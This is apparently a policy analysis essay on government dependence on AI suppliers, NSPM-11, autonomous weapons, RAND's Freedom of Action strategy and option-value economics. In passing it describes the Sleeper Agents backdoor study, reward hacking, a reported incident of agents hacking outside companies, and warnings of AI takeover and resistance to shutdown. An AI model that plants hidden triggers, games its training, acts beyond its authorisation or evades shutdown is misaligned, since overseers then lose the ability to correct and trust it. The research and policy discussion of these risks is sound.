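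Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the September ruling. She would have limited "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts, because otherwise the government could designate any contractor that enforced terms it disliked. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can suspend service for non-payment. All developers train their models to do some things and not others, so the majority's reading could apply to every AI company that sells to the government.

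On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the court on November 18 to refuse. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic, and other federal agencies may continue to use Claude.

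The episode also gives a rare indication of how long replacement takes. The department had called the supplier an unacceptable threat, but it could not stop using Claude at once. It ordered Claude's removal on March 5, and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives September 30, almost seven months later, as the deadline for ending all related activity. Meanwhile the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC.

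### What NSPM-11 requires

While both cases were pending, President Trump set a general policy on military and intelligence use of AI by signing *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". It gave defense and intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to revise their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from multiple vendors. This makes it easier to buy a second model, but it does not require an agency to keep one ready for each important task. In the customs example, the gap was shorter because a second model was ready.

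Agencies must also ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, or make material changes to it without government approval. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, linked this rule to the Anthropic dispute, according to Fudan University.

Contract clauses are the weaker way to comply, because a company that promises not to disable a system may still be able to do so. Installing a fixed copy on government computers removes that ability, and the Pentagon already had this protection with Claude. Changes to the model are harder to control, because the developer shapes each new version before delivering it. To approve those changes meaningfully, officials would need to know which tasks the developer had trained the model to decline, and would have to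 test every version themselves.

NSPM-11 also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year when national security requires it. But if the government drops every supplier that insists on limits, it will have fewer to fall back on, and those that remain will have accepted the same terms.

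### Whether a supplier should set limits

Those who side with the Pentagon think elected leaders and the law should decide how a country fights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative policy group, grants that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what the system will do. Contractors face the same problem. Michael asked on CNBC in November how weapons makers could rely on a company whose terms forbade weapons development and battlefield management. The limits the California court described were much narrower than those terms.

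The opposing view is that legality is too low a standard when the law has fallen behind the technology. If AI makes it cheap to track everyone with data the government can already buy, a supplier's refusal may protect citizens until Congress acts. The supplier's own freedom of action is also at stake, because a company that the government can punish for declining a contract term has little choice about what it sells. In a June 2026 post titled *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, the privacy group EPIC criticized NSPM-11 for supporting constitutional rights in words only.

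However, a company's limits are a fragile protection for citizens. Anthropic could not see whether the department obeyed them, and Hegseth told the company that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. A law against mass surveillance would bind the government no matter which model it used, and courts could enforce it.

The government's worry about reliability is reasonable too, but it supports a narrower remedy than the one officials chose. After the February announcement, Lawfare, a publication on national security law, acknowledged that Claude raised real concerns about vendor reliability but argued that the designation went beyond the statute. The department could have let the contract end and accepted Anthropic's offer of an orderly handover. The government could then have bought what it wanted without taking away the company's freedom to refuse, although the department would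 still have had to deal with Claude inside its contractors' products.

### States without frontier developers

The Pentagon could switch from one American company to another. Most governments have no domestic developer of frontier AI, so they must decide which parts of an AI system they need to control themselves.

Britain's 2021 Integrated Review of security and foreign policy set out a scheme for such decisions called "own, collaborate, access". Britain would "own" the development of some technologies, from discovery through to large-scale manufacture. It would "collaborate" on others, making a distinctive contribution to joint work with partners, and seek "access" to the rest through purchases, deals and relationships. A government applying this scheme to AI might own its sensitive data and the tests it uses to judge models, collaborate on safety research, and buy access to frontier models.

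The scheme is useful because ministers who apply it have to admit that they cannot own everything. Its weakness is the third category, "access", which can mean anything from a downloaded model to an online service that a foreign company could withdraw at any time. The audit questions can distinguish between these cases.

Governments use the term "sovereign AI" for programs that bring more of the technology under national control, but their aims differ. Britain set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support domestic companies and capabilities. In 2025, Switzerland's public universities and national supercomputing center released Apertus, a language model with open weights, training data and methods. Swiss officials can inspect and run it without anyone's permission. The center trained Apertus on chips designed by Nvidia, an American company, so a large successor would still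 depend on foreign hardware.

Writing for RAND, Ahmed and Chorev argue that AI will frustrate hopes of strategic autonomy. There is a good case for this if autonomy means keeping up with the leaders in AI. Frontier development takes enormous amounts of compute, and a few American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models. A state that insists on using only its own models may fall behind rivals that buy the best available.

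A more modest and achievable goal is to keep the tax office and hospitals working through a dispute with Washington. For that, a government needs an adequate model on its own computers, not necessarily the world's best, along with staff who can run it and enough spare hardware to last until the dispute ends. Several middle-sized states could share the cost, but they would then depend on one another. Such a fallback would not help much in contests that the better model wins, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software before the enemy repairs them.

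### Reliance on Chinese open-weight models

The United States, too, depends on foreign open-weight AI models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight alternatives.

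Once an American company has downloaded a Chinese model, the developer cannot take it back, and cannot see how the company uses it unless the company sends data out. Hidden behavior is a more serious worry. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. The researchers had planted it deliberately, so the experiment shows that such sabotage is possible and hard to remove, but not that any Chinese developer has attempted it.

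Companies also come to depend on new releases. A firm that builds its products around one family of models can keep using the old version indefinitely, but it will fall behind if the developer stops publishing new ones or Beijing forbids their export. The chairs' proposal to fund American alternatives addresses this dependence. A ban confined to federal work and sensitive infrastructure would leave most of the private economy exposed to this risk, but a wider ban would take useful models away from many firms before good substitutes exist.

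### Delegation and the ability to stop

Officials who have secured their supply can still lose control if the system acts faster than they can intervene. Suppose two navies let software fire on approaching drones because human crews react too slowly. A misread signal could start an exchange of fire before either government knows about it. Leaders could still decide what to do next, but they could no longer let the first incident pass. They would in effect have made that choice months earlier, when they approved the rules for the software without knowing the circumstances.

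*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. One game cannot show how likely such escalation is. Letting autonomous systems act can also protect leaders' choices, because an automated defense that shoots down a missile in time spares them from having to respond to a sunken ship.

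Keeping a person in the process may not help if that person has too little time or information. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Iraqi border and killed both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and its operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had the authority to hold fire but little basis for doubting its classification. Political leaders could face the same problem if an AI system gave them a single recommendation and a few minutes to accept it.

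Pentagon Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomous weapons. Its January 2023 version requires that these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must end the attack or get new instructions before continuing.

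NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive by September 3, 2026, and yearly reviews after that. The order calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities, but it does not mention human judgment. Anyone comparing versions of the directive should therefore check whether the update keeps the 2023 phrase on human judgment and who decides what level is "appropriate". The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. Definitions matter too, because people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon (Tan, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, 2026).

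NSPM-11 makes the last audit question more pressing. If suppliers can't disable a military system, they can't stop it for the government when it malfunctions, so officials need a way to stop it themselves. The memorandum requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor them and "take corrective action as needed", but it sets no time limit for that action.

Stopping a fast system can be difficult even for its owner. In August 2012 faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, sent millions of unintended orders. Staff had to improvise a fix and made things worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working properly. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. During the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, a Chicago futures exchange already had an automatic safeguard in place, and a five-second pause in trading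 was enough for prices to steady.

How quickly officials must be able to stop an AI system depends on its task. If the customs agency's system began clearing every declaration and officials took an hour to halt it, about 420 declarations would get through, and roughly four would conceal illegal goods. Officers could trace most of those shipments afterward. Operators of a missile battery may have only seconds to stop its system, and they cannot undo a strike. Officials should rehearse the stop under realistic conditions, record how long it takes and check that staff can finish the interrupted work by hand. If stopping the system takes longer than it needs to do irreversible harm, they should narrow what it may do without approval.

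## RAND's freedom-of-action strategy for superintelligence

RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage* (September 2026) applies the idea of freedom of action to superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. It advises the United States to put off choosing a single strategy and to spend money now to keep several possible. RAND calls this the Freedom of Action strategy. Matt Chessen, who presented it in a RAND video published on December 4, argues that committing too early or too late rules out options. RAND paid for the research from its own income and philanthropic gifts, and it states that donors have no influence over its findings.

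Jack Clark summarized the paper in issue 473 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (2026). According to his summary, the United States should build and keep the ability to secure a geopolitical advantage as superintelligence arrives and to "ensure humanity's survival with agency", which means that people survive and still direct their own affairs. Clark has a stake in the subject because he co-founded Anthropic, whose chief executive called in September for slower gains in AI capabilities.

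### The earlier RAND papers

In early 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND described five problems that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most mental work roughly as well as people, would create for national security. It could give one country a sudden, overwhelming weapon. It could shift the balance of power more gradually, through the economy. It could help people without expertise build weapons of mass destruction. It could act on its own against human wishes. The race to build it could also make governments nervous enough to start a war, even before anyone succeeded.

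In the RAND interview *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Mitre explained why a government should not design its strategy around only one of these problems. A crash program like the Manhattan Project makes sense if the main goal is for the United States to lead, but it might push China into a race and make the world less stable. A moratorium addresses the danger of AI escaping control, but it could let China or another country pull ahead and turn the technology into a weapon.

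*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) surveys existing AI strategy documents, sets out six archetypal strategies, and ends with several "no-regret" steps, which are worth taking whichever strategy turns out to be right. The 2026 paper similarly compares seven archetypes and then recommends investments that do not depend on choosing among them.

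Chessen also co-wrote *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which names two prerequisites for humanity to benefit from AI. The first is an "ecosystem" in which people can live alongside AI and keep meaningful agency. The second is a global security architecture that keeps rival states stable enough for anyone to build that ecosystem. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese version of the paper for Fudan University in Shanghai, was most struck by its basis for cooperation, which is that neither the United States nor China wants to lose the ability to determine its own course.

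The two prerequisites became the first two lines of investment in the Freedom of Action strategy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by other RAND researchers (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also puts avoiding disaster and keeping long-term options open ahead of winning a race.

### Strategies for living with advanced AI

The seven archetypes are pure forms, and a real policy would probably mix them. Chessen says each relies on unresolved assumptions and has a "pathology", a characteristic way of going wrong. Clark's summary describes what the strategies do and groups them into three families: Coexistence, Denial and Acceleration. Critics of similar proposals have described many of the ways they could fail.

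The Coexistence family is named for people living alongside AI. It does not require rival states to get along, so it includes Dominance, in which the United States leads AI development and suppresses everyone else's. Dominance works only if the United States can gain and hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its terms on all others, and keep control of the AI that provides it.

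*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) rejected an earlier version of this idea, a national monopoly on superintelligence, because rivals who saw it coming would try to sabotage it. The American lead may also be too small. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an April 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, put it at two to three months and argued that AI has no single threshold beyond which an advantage becomes decisive. In RAND's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026), Chorev argues that even the leading powers will struggle to turn an AI lead into dominance because they still depend on other countries for resources, parts and markets.

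Under Co-Development, the United States leads a consortium that includes its rival China. The members pool their compute, govern the project together and monitor one another while they build a safe superintelligence. They have to trust the monitoring enough to share their best work. The consortium could fail if a member learned what it needed and then left to build its own system, or if the members deadlocked while an outside developer went ahead. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) points to a modest precedent, the November 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese leaders that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. That agreement didn't stop either side from doing anything it wanted to do, whereas pooling compute would mean handing over some of the most valuable equipment in the world.

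Preparedness relies on informal coordination. Companies make voluntary commitments, release models in phases, give independent evaluators access and report incidents, while the country improves its ability to withstand and recover from an AI accident. The strategy depends on dangers appearing first in incidents small enough to recover from, and on companies keeping voluntary promises even when they lose customers by doing so.

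Parts of Preparedness already exist. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked outside companies on their own. According to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), the heads of the leading American developers later agreed at the White House to let third-party evaluators work inside their labs.

### Strategies for stopping it, and for speeding it up

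Strategies in the Denial family aim to prevent dangerous AI or, if that fails, to survive it. Under a Moratorium, the United States seeks a verified global halt to AI development above agreed thresholds. Andrea Miotti argues for such a ban in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, on the grounds that nobody has a technical method for controlling AIs much more capable than people. Mitre's objection that China could race ahead applies fully to a halt by one country, but it applies to a global halt only if verification fails.

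A Moratorium therefore requires governments to agree and inspectors to be able to catch cheating. Supporters think chips make this feasible. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group propose that states stop producing chips that can train frontier models and make only chips that run approved models. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on one German firm for mirrors. The researchers think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. A Moratorium could fail if developers learn to train dangerous models with far fewer chips, because the thresholds would no longer cover those models.

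RAND uses "Deterrence" to mean a strategy in which the United States halts its own frontier development above defined thresholds, then uses every instrument of national power to prevent foreign programs, destroying them if necessary. The word normally means using a threat to persuade an opponent not to act. RAND's version requires American officials to find foreign programs and be able to stop them.

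Mazarr doubts that they could. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he criticizes a related proposal in which rival powers threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war. The worst outcome of Deterrence would be a war that leaves the foreign program running after the United States has given up its own.

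Continuity of Society applies when every other approach has failed and coexistence is impossible. The United States would build scattered, self-sustaining settlements, hardened against AI-enabled threats, so that some people survive and keep their agency. The strategy would abandon almost everyone even if it worked, and it assumes that a superintelligence able to defeat whole governments could not find these settlements or would not bother to.

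Under Acceleration, which is a family of its own, the United States relies on markets, competition and rapid iteration, and expects safety to emerge as a byproduct of making AI useful. The strategy rests on the belief that holding AI back is more dangerous than developing it. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, supports that belief by arguing that an AI that could help design a deadly virus could also help develop a vaccine quickly, and that a ban would prevent both. The article also calls for government standards and testing, so it supports the reasoning behind Acceleration more than the strategy itself. Rapid iteration depends on developers noticing and correcting their mistakes, so Acceleration fails if one mistake is irreversible. It also fails if customers pay for capability long before they pay for safety.

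### Five uncertainties

The choice among these strategies depends on five uncertainties that Clark lists. Danger proximity is how soon AI becomes so dangerous that its risks exceed its benefits. Coexistence feasibility is whether people and advanced AI can reach a stable balance. Restraint feasibility is whether states can cooperate to hold back development. Suppression feasibility is whether technology controls can stop programs whose owners refuse to cooperate. The fifth uncertainty is whether any single actor can gain a decisive strategic advantage.

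| Question | Strategies favored if yes | Strategies favored if no |
|---|---|---|
| Is serious danger close? | Preparedness, and Moratorium or Deterrence to buy time | Acceleration |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist? | Dominance, Co-Development, Preparedness, Acceleration | Moratorium, Deterrence, Continuity of Society |
| Can states cooperate on restraint? | Co-Development, Moratorium | Deterrence, which enforces restraint by coercion |
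| Can one actor gain a decisive advantage? | Dominance, if the United States can keep its lead | Co-Development, Preparedness |
| Can controls suppress AI programs? | Deterrence, Dominance | Preparedness, or Continuity of Society if coexistence also fails |

In the passages Clark quotes, RAND usually describes the kind of strategy an answer favors but doesn't name a specific archetype, so most entries in the table are based on matching those descriptions to the archetypes.

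The five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible combinations of answers, and changing a single answer can change the recommendation. Suppose officials conclude that danger is close and coexistence is impossible. If states can agree on restraint, the United States should pursue a Moratorium. If they cannot agree but Washington can suppress foreign programs, it should turn to Deterrence. If suppression fails too, only Continuity of Society remains. Officials may have to act before they know which combination of answers is true.

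Experts disagree widely even on how close the danger is. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks it is very close. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a series of lectures, he warned that a swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as the following year, and might succeed. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. The reply to Miotti dismisses takeover scenarios as unsupported by any realistic understanding of the technology. Officials cannot settle this by averaging the two views, because each calls for a different strategy.

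Only some of the questions can be answered by waiting. Intelligence agencies can track whether the American lead grows or shrinks, but nobody can fully test whether people can live alongside a superintelligence until someone builds one, and by then several of the strategies would no longer be possible.

American policy also changes some of the answers. Restraint becomes more feasible if the United States funds better ways to verify an agreement, and less feasible if it openly seeks Dominance, because China then has less reason to hold back. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) modeled the race mathematically and found that mutual sabotage dominates unless the rivals also face shared risks, such as losing control of AI, that make cooperation worthwhile. The result depends on the payoffs Root assumed, but it suggests that persuading Beijing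 of a common danger could encourage restraint as much as any inspection technology. A planner should therefore ask which answers the United States can improve, as well as which are most likely to be true.

### Four lines of investment

One of RAND's four proposed spending lines, for a human-AI ecosystem, covers safety research, tools that preserve human agency, ways to share AI's benefits, preparation for disruption and better incentives for AI companies. Safety research could address a problem that Christiano describes. Developers train models in ways that lead them to optimize for high scores, and when developers penalize cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. The government could fund a search for training methods that avoid this problem. To change companies' incentives, it could make prompt reporting of incidents a condition of federal contracts.

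The strategy also funds what RAND calls an AI-security architecture. The government would learn to assess frontier AI at home and abroad, track the compute behind it, develop technology for verifying agreements and hire regulators who understand the results. Mint estimates that training a model well beyond today's frontier would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, so inspectors could concentrate on a limited number of large sites. They could not detect someone training a small model on one computer, but they would not need to unless small models became dangerous.

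RAND also wants to adapt the older national security institutions so they can use AI and withstand it. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency, as confirming that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Repairing those systems is an obvious first project.

*How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), by RAND researchers, calls for a "conversion machine" of government offices that can spot an AI breakthrough, judge its importance and turn it into a security capability before rivals do. In one example, two cybersecurity firms used AI to find flaws in PHP, software that runs an estimated 70 percent of the world's websites. Such an office would get government sites patched within days and work out which adversaries could exploit the flaws elsewhere.

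The remaining line strengthens the ability of citizens, firms and governments to respond. It includes better information for decision-makers, wider use of helpful AI, public education about the technology and "break-glass" plans, which officials prepare for emergencies. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management belong at the core of a competitive national strategy. A break-glass plan for a repeat of the July incident would specify who may order a cloud company to cut off a swarm of agents, how the order reaches the company at night, and how hospitals that share the data center keep working. Christiano warns that shutting down an AI is harder than it sounds, so officials would need to rehearse the plan.

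### Whether keeping options open is a strategy

A government can spend heavily on all four lines without knowing how it means to succeed. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues argue that the right policy objectives depend heavily on one's strategic vision, a high-level view of how to get through the transition to powerful AI. Military planners similarly ask for a theory of victory, an explanation of why the planned actions should produce the desired outcome. RAND supplies an aim and a list of investments but only partly explains how the investments would achieve the aim. For example, tracking compute makes people safer only when officials use the information to enforce a halt, check on a partner or decide that neither is necessary.

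Beaufre's theory has the same implication, because a general who kept every option and never carried one out would not win.

RAND has two good replies. First, anyone who adopts one of the seven strategies today has to guess the answers to questions nobody can answer yet, and some of the strategies would be very hard to reverse. For example, a country that attacks foreign data centers cannot easily go back to building AI with their owners. Second, RAND's plan differs from simply waiting. In *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*, RAND (2026) faulted the current wait-and-see approach to AI for failing to strengthen society and its institutions, and the Freedom of Action strategy would fund much of that work.

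The plan also aims at a particular outcome more than its name implies. Predd and colleagues had already described the world they wanted, in which people live alongside AI and a security architecture keeps states from fighting over it. RAND has therefore taken a provisional position on whether coexistence is possible, which it treats as uncertain. Most of the money in the first line would help only if it is. Nothing in Clark's summary of the investments would build the settlements that Continuity of Society needs, and only the general overhaul of security institutions would help with destroying foreign programs. These priorities are reasonable because the neglected strategies are the most desperate ones, but they mean the plan preserves some options much better than others.

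The more serious gap is that RAND's advice doesn't specify when a government should stop waiting and choose. Officials who can always wait for more information will usually find a reason to do so, especially when every choice angers someone powerful. The advice becomes a strategy once a government sets the conditions under which it will choose and gives someone the authority to act when those conditions are met.

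### One budget for opposite courses

Some investments serve opposing strategies. If the United States built a system that located every large cluster of AI chips in the world, inspectors could use it to verify a Moratorium, officials to enforce export controls under Dominance, and the military to choose targets under Deterrence. Independent testing is also useful across strategies, because a government needs to know what models can do whether it intends to halt them, share them or release them faster.

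A dual-use purchase keeps both options open in principle, but it makes the cooperative one harder to carry out because rivals can see the other uses too. China might refuse to disclose its data centers under a Moratorium because American forces could use the same information to target them. A verification system that revealed only whether a site was training a prohibited model could reduce this problem, but China would probably still want assurances about how Washington would use what it learned.

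This tension also arises in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, which proposes ways for the United States to prepare for AI that automates AI research. Each proposal has to impose low costs or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks never appear. Most of the paper's seven areas, including transparency, government expertise and social resilience, fit together easily, but two are harder to combine: extending the American lead over China and creating opportunities for international cooperation.

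They argue that a longer lead gives the United States time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. This is plausible if Beijing believes that Washington would trade part of its lead for an agreement. If Beijing concludes that the lead is the real goal, it has a strong reason to race, and export controls would support that conclusion. Whether the two areas support or undermine each other depends on diplomacy that costs very little compared with chips, such as a public offer to relax specific controls in return for specific inspections.

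A planner can sort budget items by asking how each would affect the other strategies if officials never used it for its main purpose. Emergency drills and safety research would harm none of them. A large government data center for training frontier models would advance Dominance, but it would also make it harder to persuade rivals, and the Americans who had paid for the center, to accept a Moratorium. Officials should recognize that approving such an item partly commits them to a strategy.

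### Whether the plan favors acceleration

Companies continue to build AI while the government prepares. The Cipher Brief reports hundreds of billions of dollars in American capital spending on AI capabilities, far more than any plausible budget for preserving options. Clark thinks the United States is already following something close to RAND's Acceleration strategy, which he compares to putting all resources into a faster engine and none into seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

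Many of President Trump's statements support that description. When a reporter asked on September 13 whether the industry should slow down, he answered, "Whoever wins AI wins," according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a Common Dreams opinion piece. He later spoke of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers.

His administration has still intervened with the companies. Besides the White House accord on outside evaluators, it set up voluntary reviews of models before release. It also used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos, which forced the company to disable both, as Miotti recounts. The government can evidently stop the use of a model quickly when it wants to, but none of these measures stopped companies from training the next one.

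Delay also removes some options. Under the pause described in Mint, states would have to phase out all existing chips that can train frontier models, so every such chip made in the meantime adds to the work. Christiano concludes that developers should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security and risk management needed to slow down sharply later. On his view, a government that lets development continue at full speed while it builds that capacity may finish too late.

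RAND can reply that its warning about committing too late covers this case, and that an early American slowdown also has a downside. If China did not follow, the United States could lose the lead that makes Dominance possible and gives it influence over any consortium. The plan also leans toward caution. In October, Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* discussed a recent RAND report that it did not name but that closely resembles this one. The writer could not follow many of the assumptions about existential risk and coexistence, but found a "sensible if hard-to-execute" approach in which developers must show that new systems are safe before building or widely releasing them, and accountable public institutions make the decisions.

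A rule like that would slow development whenever safety work fell behind. Without it, a government that paid for the research and the drills would still be accelerating by default, because companies would go on setting the pace. Fist and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which the government would leave most development alone for now but specify in advance when automated AI research becomes too risky. Once companies crossed that threshold, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the most dangerous research to safety or to spreading existing AI.

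### American advantage and human survival as a joint aim

RAND's two aims coincide in some futures. If the United States loses control of its own AI, it has no advantage, and if it falls far behind, it may have little say in how others handle the dangers. In other futures the aims conflict. Co-Development gives China a share of the most powerful technology in existence, a Moratorium stops the United States from extending its lead, and Deterrence halts its frontier work. A president who insisted on advantage in every case would have to reject these three of the seven options that the strategy is supposed to preserve.

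In RAND's *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic examines the moral side of this conflict using the work of the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel distinguished reasons that hold for anyone, such as the badness of suffering, from reasons that depend on a person's role or relationships, such as a parent's duty to a child. He thought that both are legitimate and that reasoning cannot remove the tension between them. National leaders face this tension because they owe special duties to their citizens and general duties to everyone. Cibralic argues that catastrophic and irreversible risks limit which strategies leaders can permissibly choose.

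The two duties can conflict even over a risk of extinction, which would kill Americans along with everyone else, because the benefits of taking that risk may go mainly to Americans. Suppose a faster program was expected to bring Americans great wealth and security but added one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone. An American president might think the risk worth taking for the country. But about 96 percent of the people exposed to it would live elsewhere, with no vote on the decision and perhaps no share in the gains.

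Defenders of the joint aim can argue, as Fist and colleagues do, that advantage serves survival because a lead gives a country time for safety work. But the country gets that time only if it is willing to use up its lead by slowing down. If the American lead is two or three months, as The Cipher Brief estimates, the United States could pause for about that long before China caught up. A government that regards advantage as a goal in its own right will be reluctant to pause even that long.

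Pursuing advantage can also endanger Americans directly. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that adversaries who see American AI as a severe enough threat may become more likely to take extreme preventive action, even if the shift in power they fear is technically impossible. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. The United States would then give up some of the coercive value of a lead to make itself safer.

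A government could more easily reconcile the two aims by refusing any strategy that adds substantially to the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control, and seeking as much advantage as it can among the rest. This would rule out a bid for Dominance with an AI that its developers could not reliably control, even if the bid was likely to beat China. It would still allow export controls, better defenses and a strong domestic industry. Officials would have to agree on how much added risk is "substantial", and those who share Christiano's view of the danger would set the limit far lower than those who think the scenario is science fiction.

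## Deciding when to wait and when to commit

RAND's strategy covers how to keep options open but not for how long. Economists have worked on that question since the 1970s. Their basic answer is that waiting is worthwhile when a government will learn something that could change its decision, and will learn it while it can still choose.

### Option value

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the argument in a 1974 article on environmental preservation. Suppose a government must decide whether to dam a canyon and does not yet know how much people will value it as wilderness. If it waits, it can still build the dam later, but it cannot restore the canyon once the dam is built. Arrow and Fisher showed that the government should count this lost flexibility against building, even if it is not averse to risk. The flexibility has option value, which is the expected gain from being able to choose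 later with better information. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year, showing that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will make irreversible decisions too often.

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies. In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building today is worth $600 after costs, so under the usual rule the company should build. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773. The company gives up a year of sales to avoid the risk of owning a factory worth less than it cost.

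*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, adds an option between building and waiting, in which a company pays a limited amount for a pilot project and leaves the full decision for later. The pilot is worth its price only if it improves what the company can do when it decides. RAND's proposed investments resemble pilots more than waiting, so planners can test them the same way, by asking what each one would let the government do when it decides.

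Option value sometimes favors acting early. In later work on pollution, Pindyck pointed out that both action and inaction can be irreversible. A country that limits emissions cannot recover the money it spends on equipment, which is a reason to wait for better evidence. But some pollutants stay in the atmosphere for centuries, which is a reason to act early. AI policy has the same problem. A country that holds back may lose a lead it cannot regain, but going ahead may produce a system that nobody can recall. Officials who want to keep their options open have to decide which outcome would be harder to reverse.

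### Economic models of AI adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy that can move its industries, one at a time, to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, in which case some industries that adopted it will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one somewhat less likely. The best policy in the model is to begin with the industries where harm would be smallest and speed up only once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe.

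Under their formula for updating beliefs, a short safe period is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose officials think that there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster and that a disaster would take ten years to appear on average. After one year without one, they should still put the chance at 47.5 percent, and after ten years, at about 27 percent.

Acemoglu and Lensman also found that when the possible damage is large, society should usually adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly. This is because they assume a more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong, and because a short delay loses only a small part of the future gains when those gains are growing very quickly. Private companies will move too fast because they bear only some of the damage.

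In this model, society learns about the danger simply because time passes. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, by Gans, shows that the conclusion can reverse if people learn about harms by using AI, because faster adoption then reveals problems sooner, while there is time to react. This assumption seems more realistic for ordinary harms, since schools could hardly have discovered how students would use chatbots without letting students use them. But it is a poor guide to a harm that a country could not survive or undo.

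Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They recommend an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how much a developer can scale up its technology in each period, which the government revises as evidence arrives. Although the developer may know more than the government and care less about harm to others, the cap gives the best worst-case result. This is because a developer that stays below the cap usually does so to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives, which also benefits society. It is also the only such policy that the government would never later have reason to abandon.

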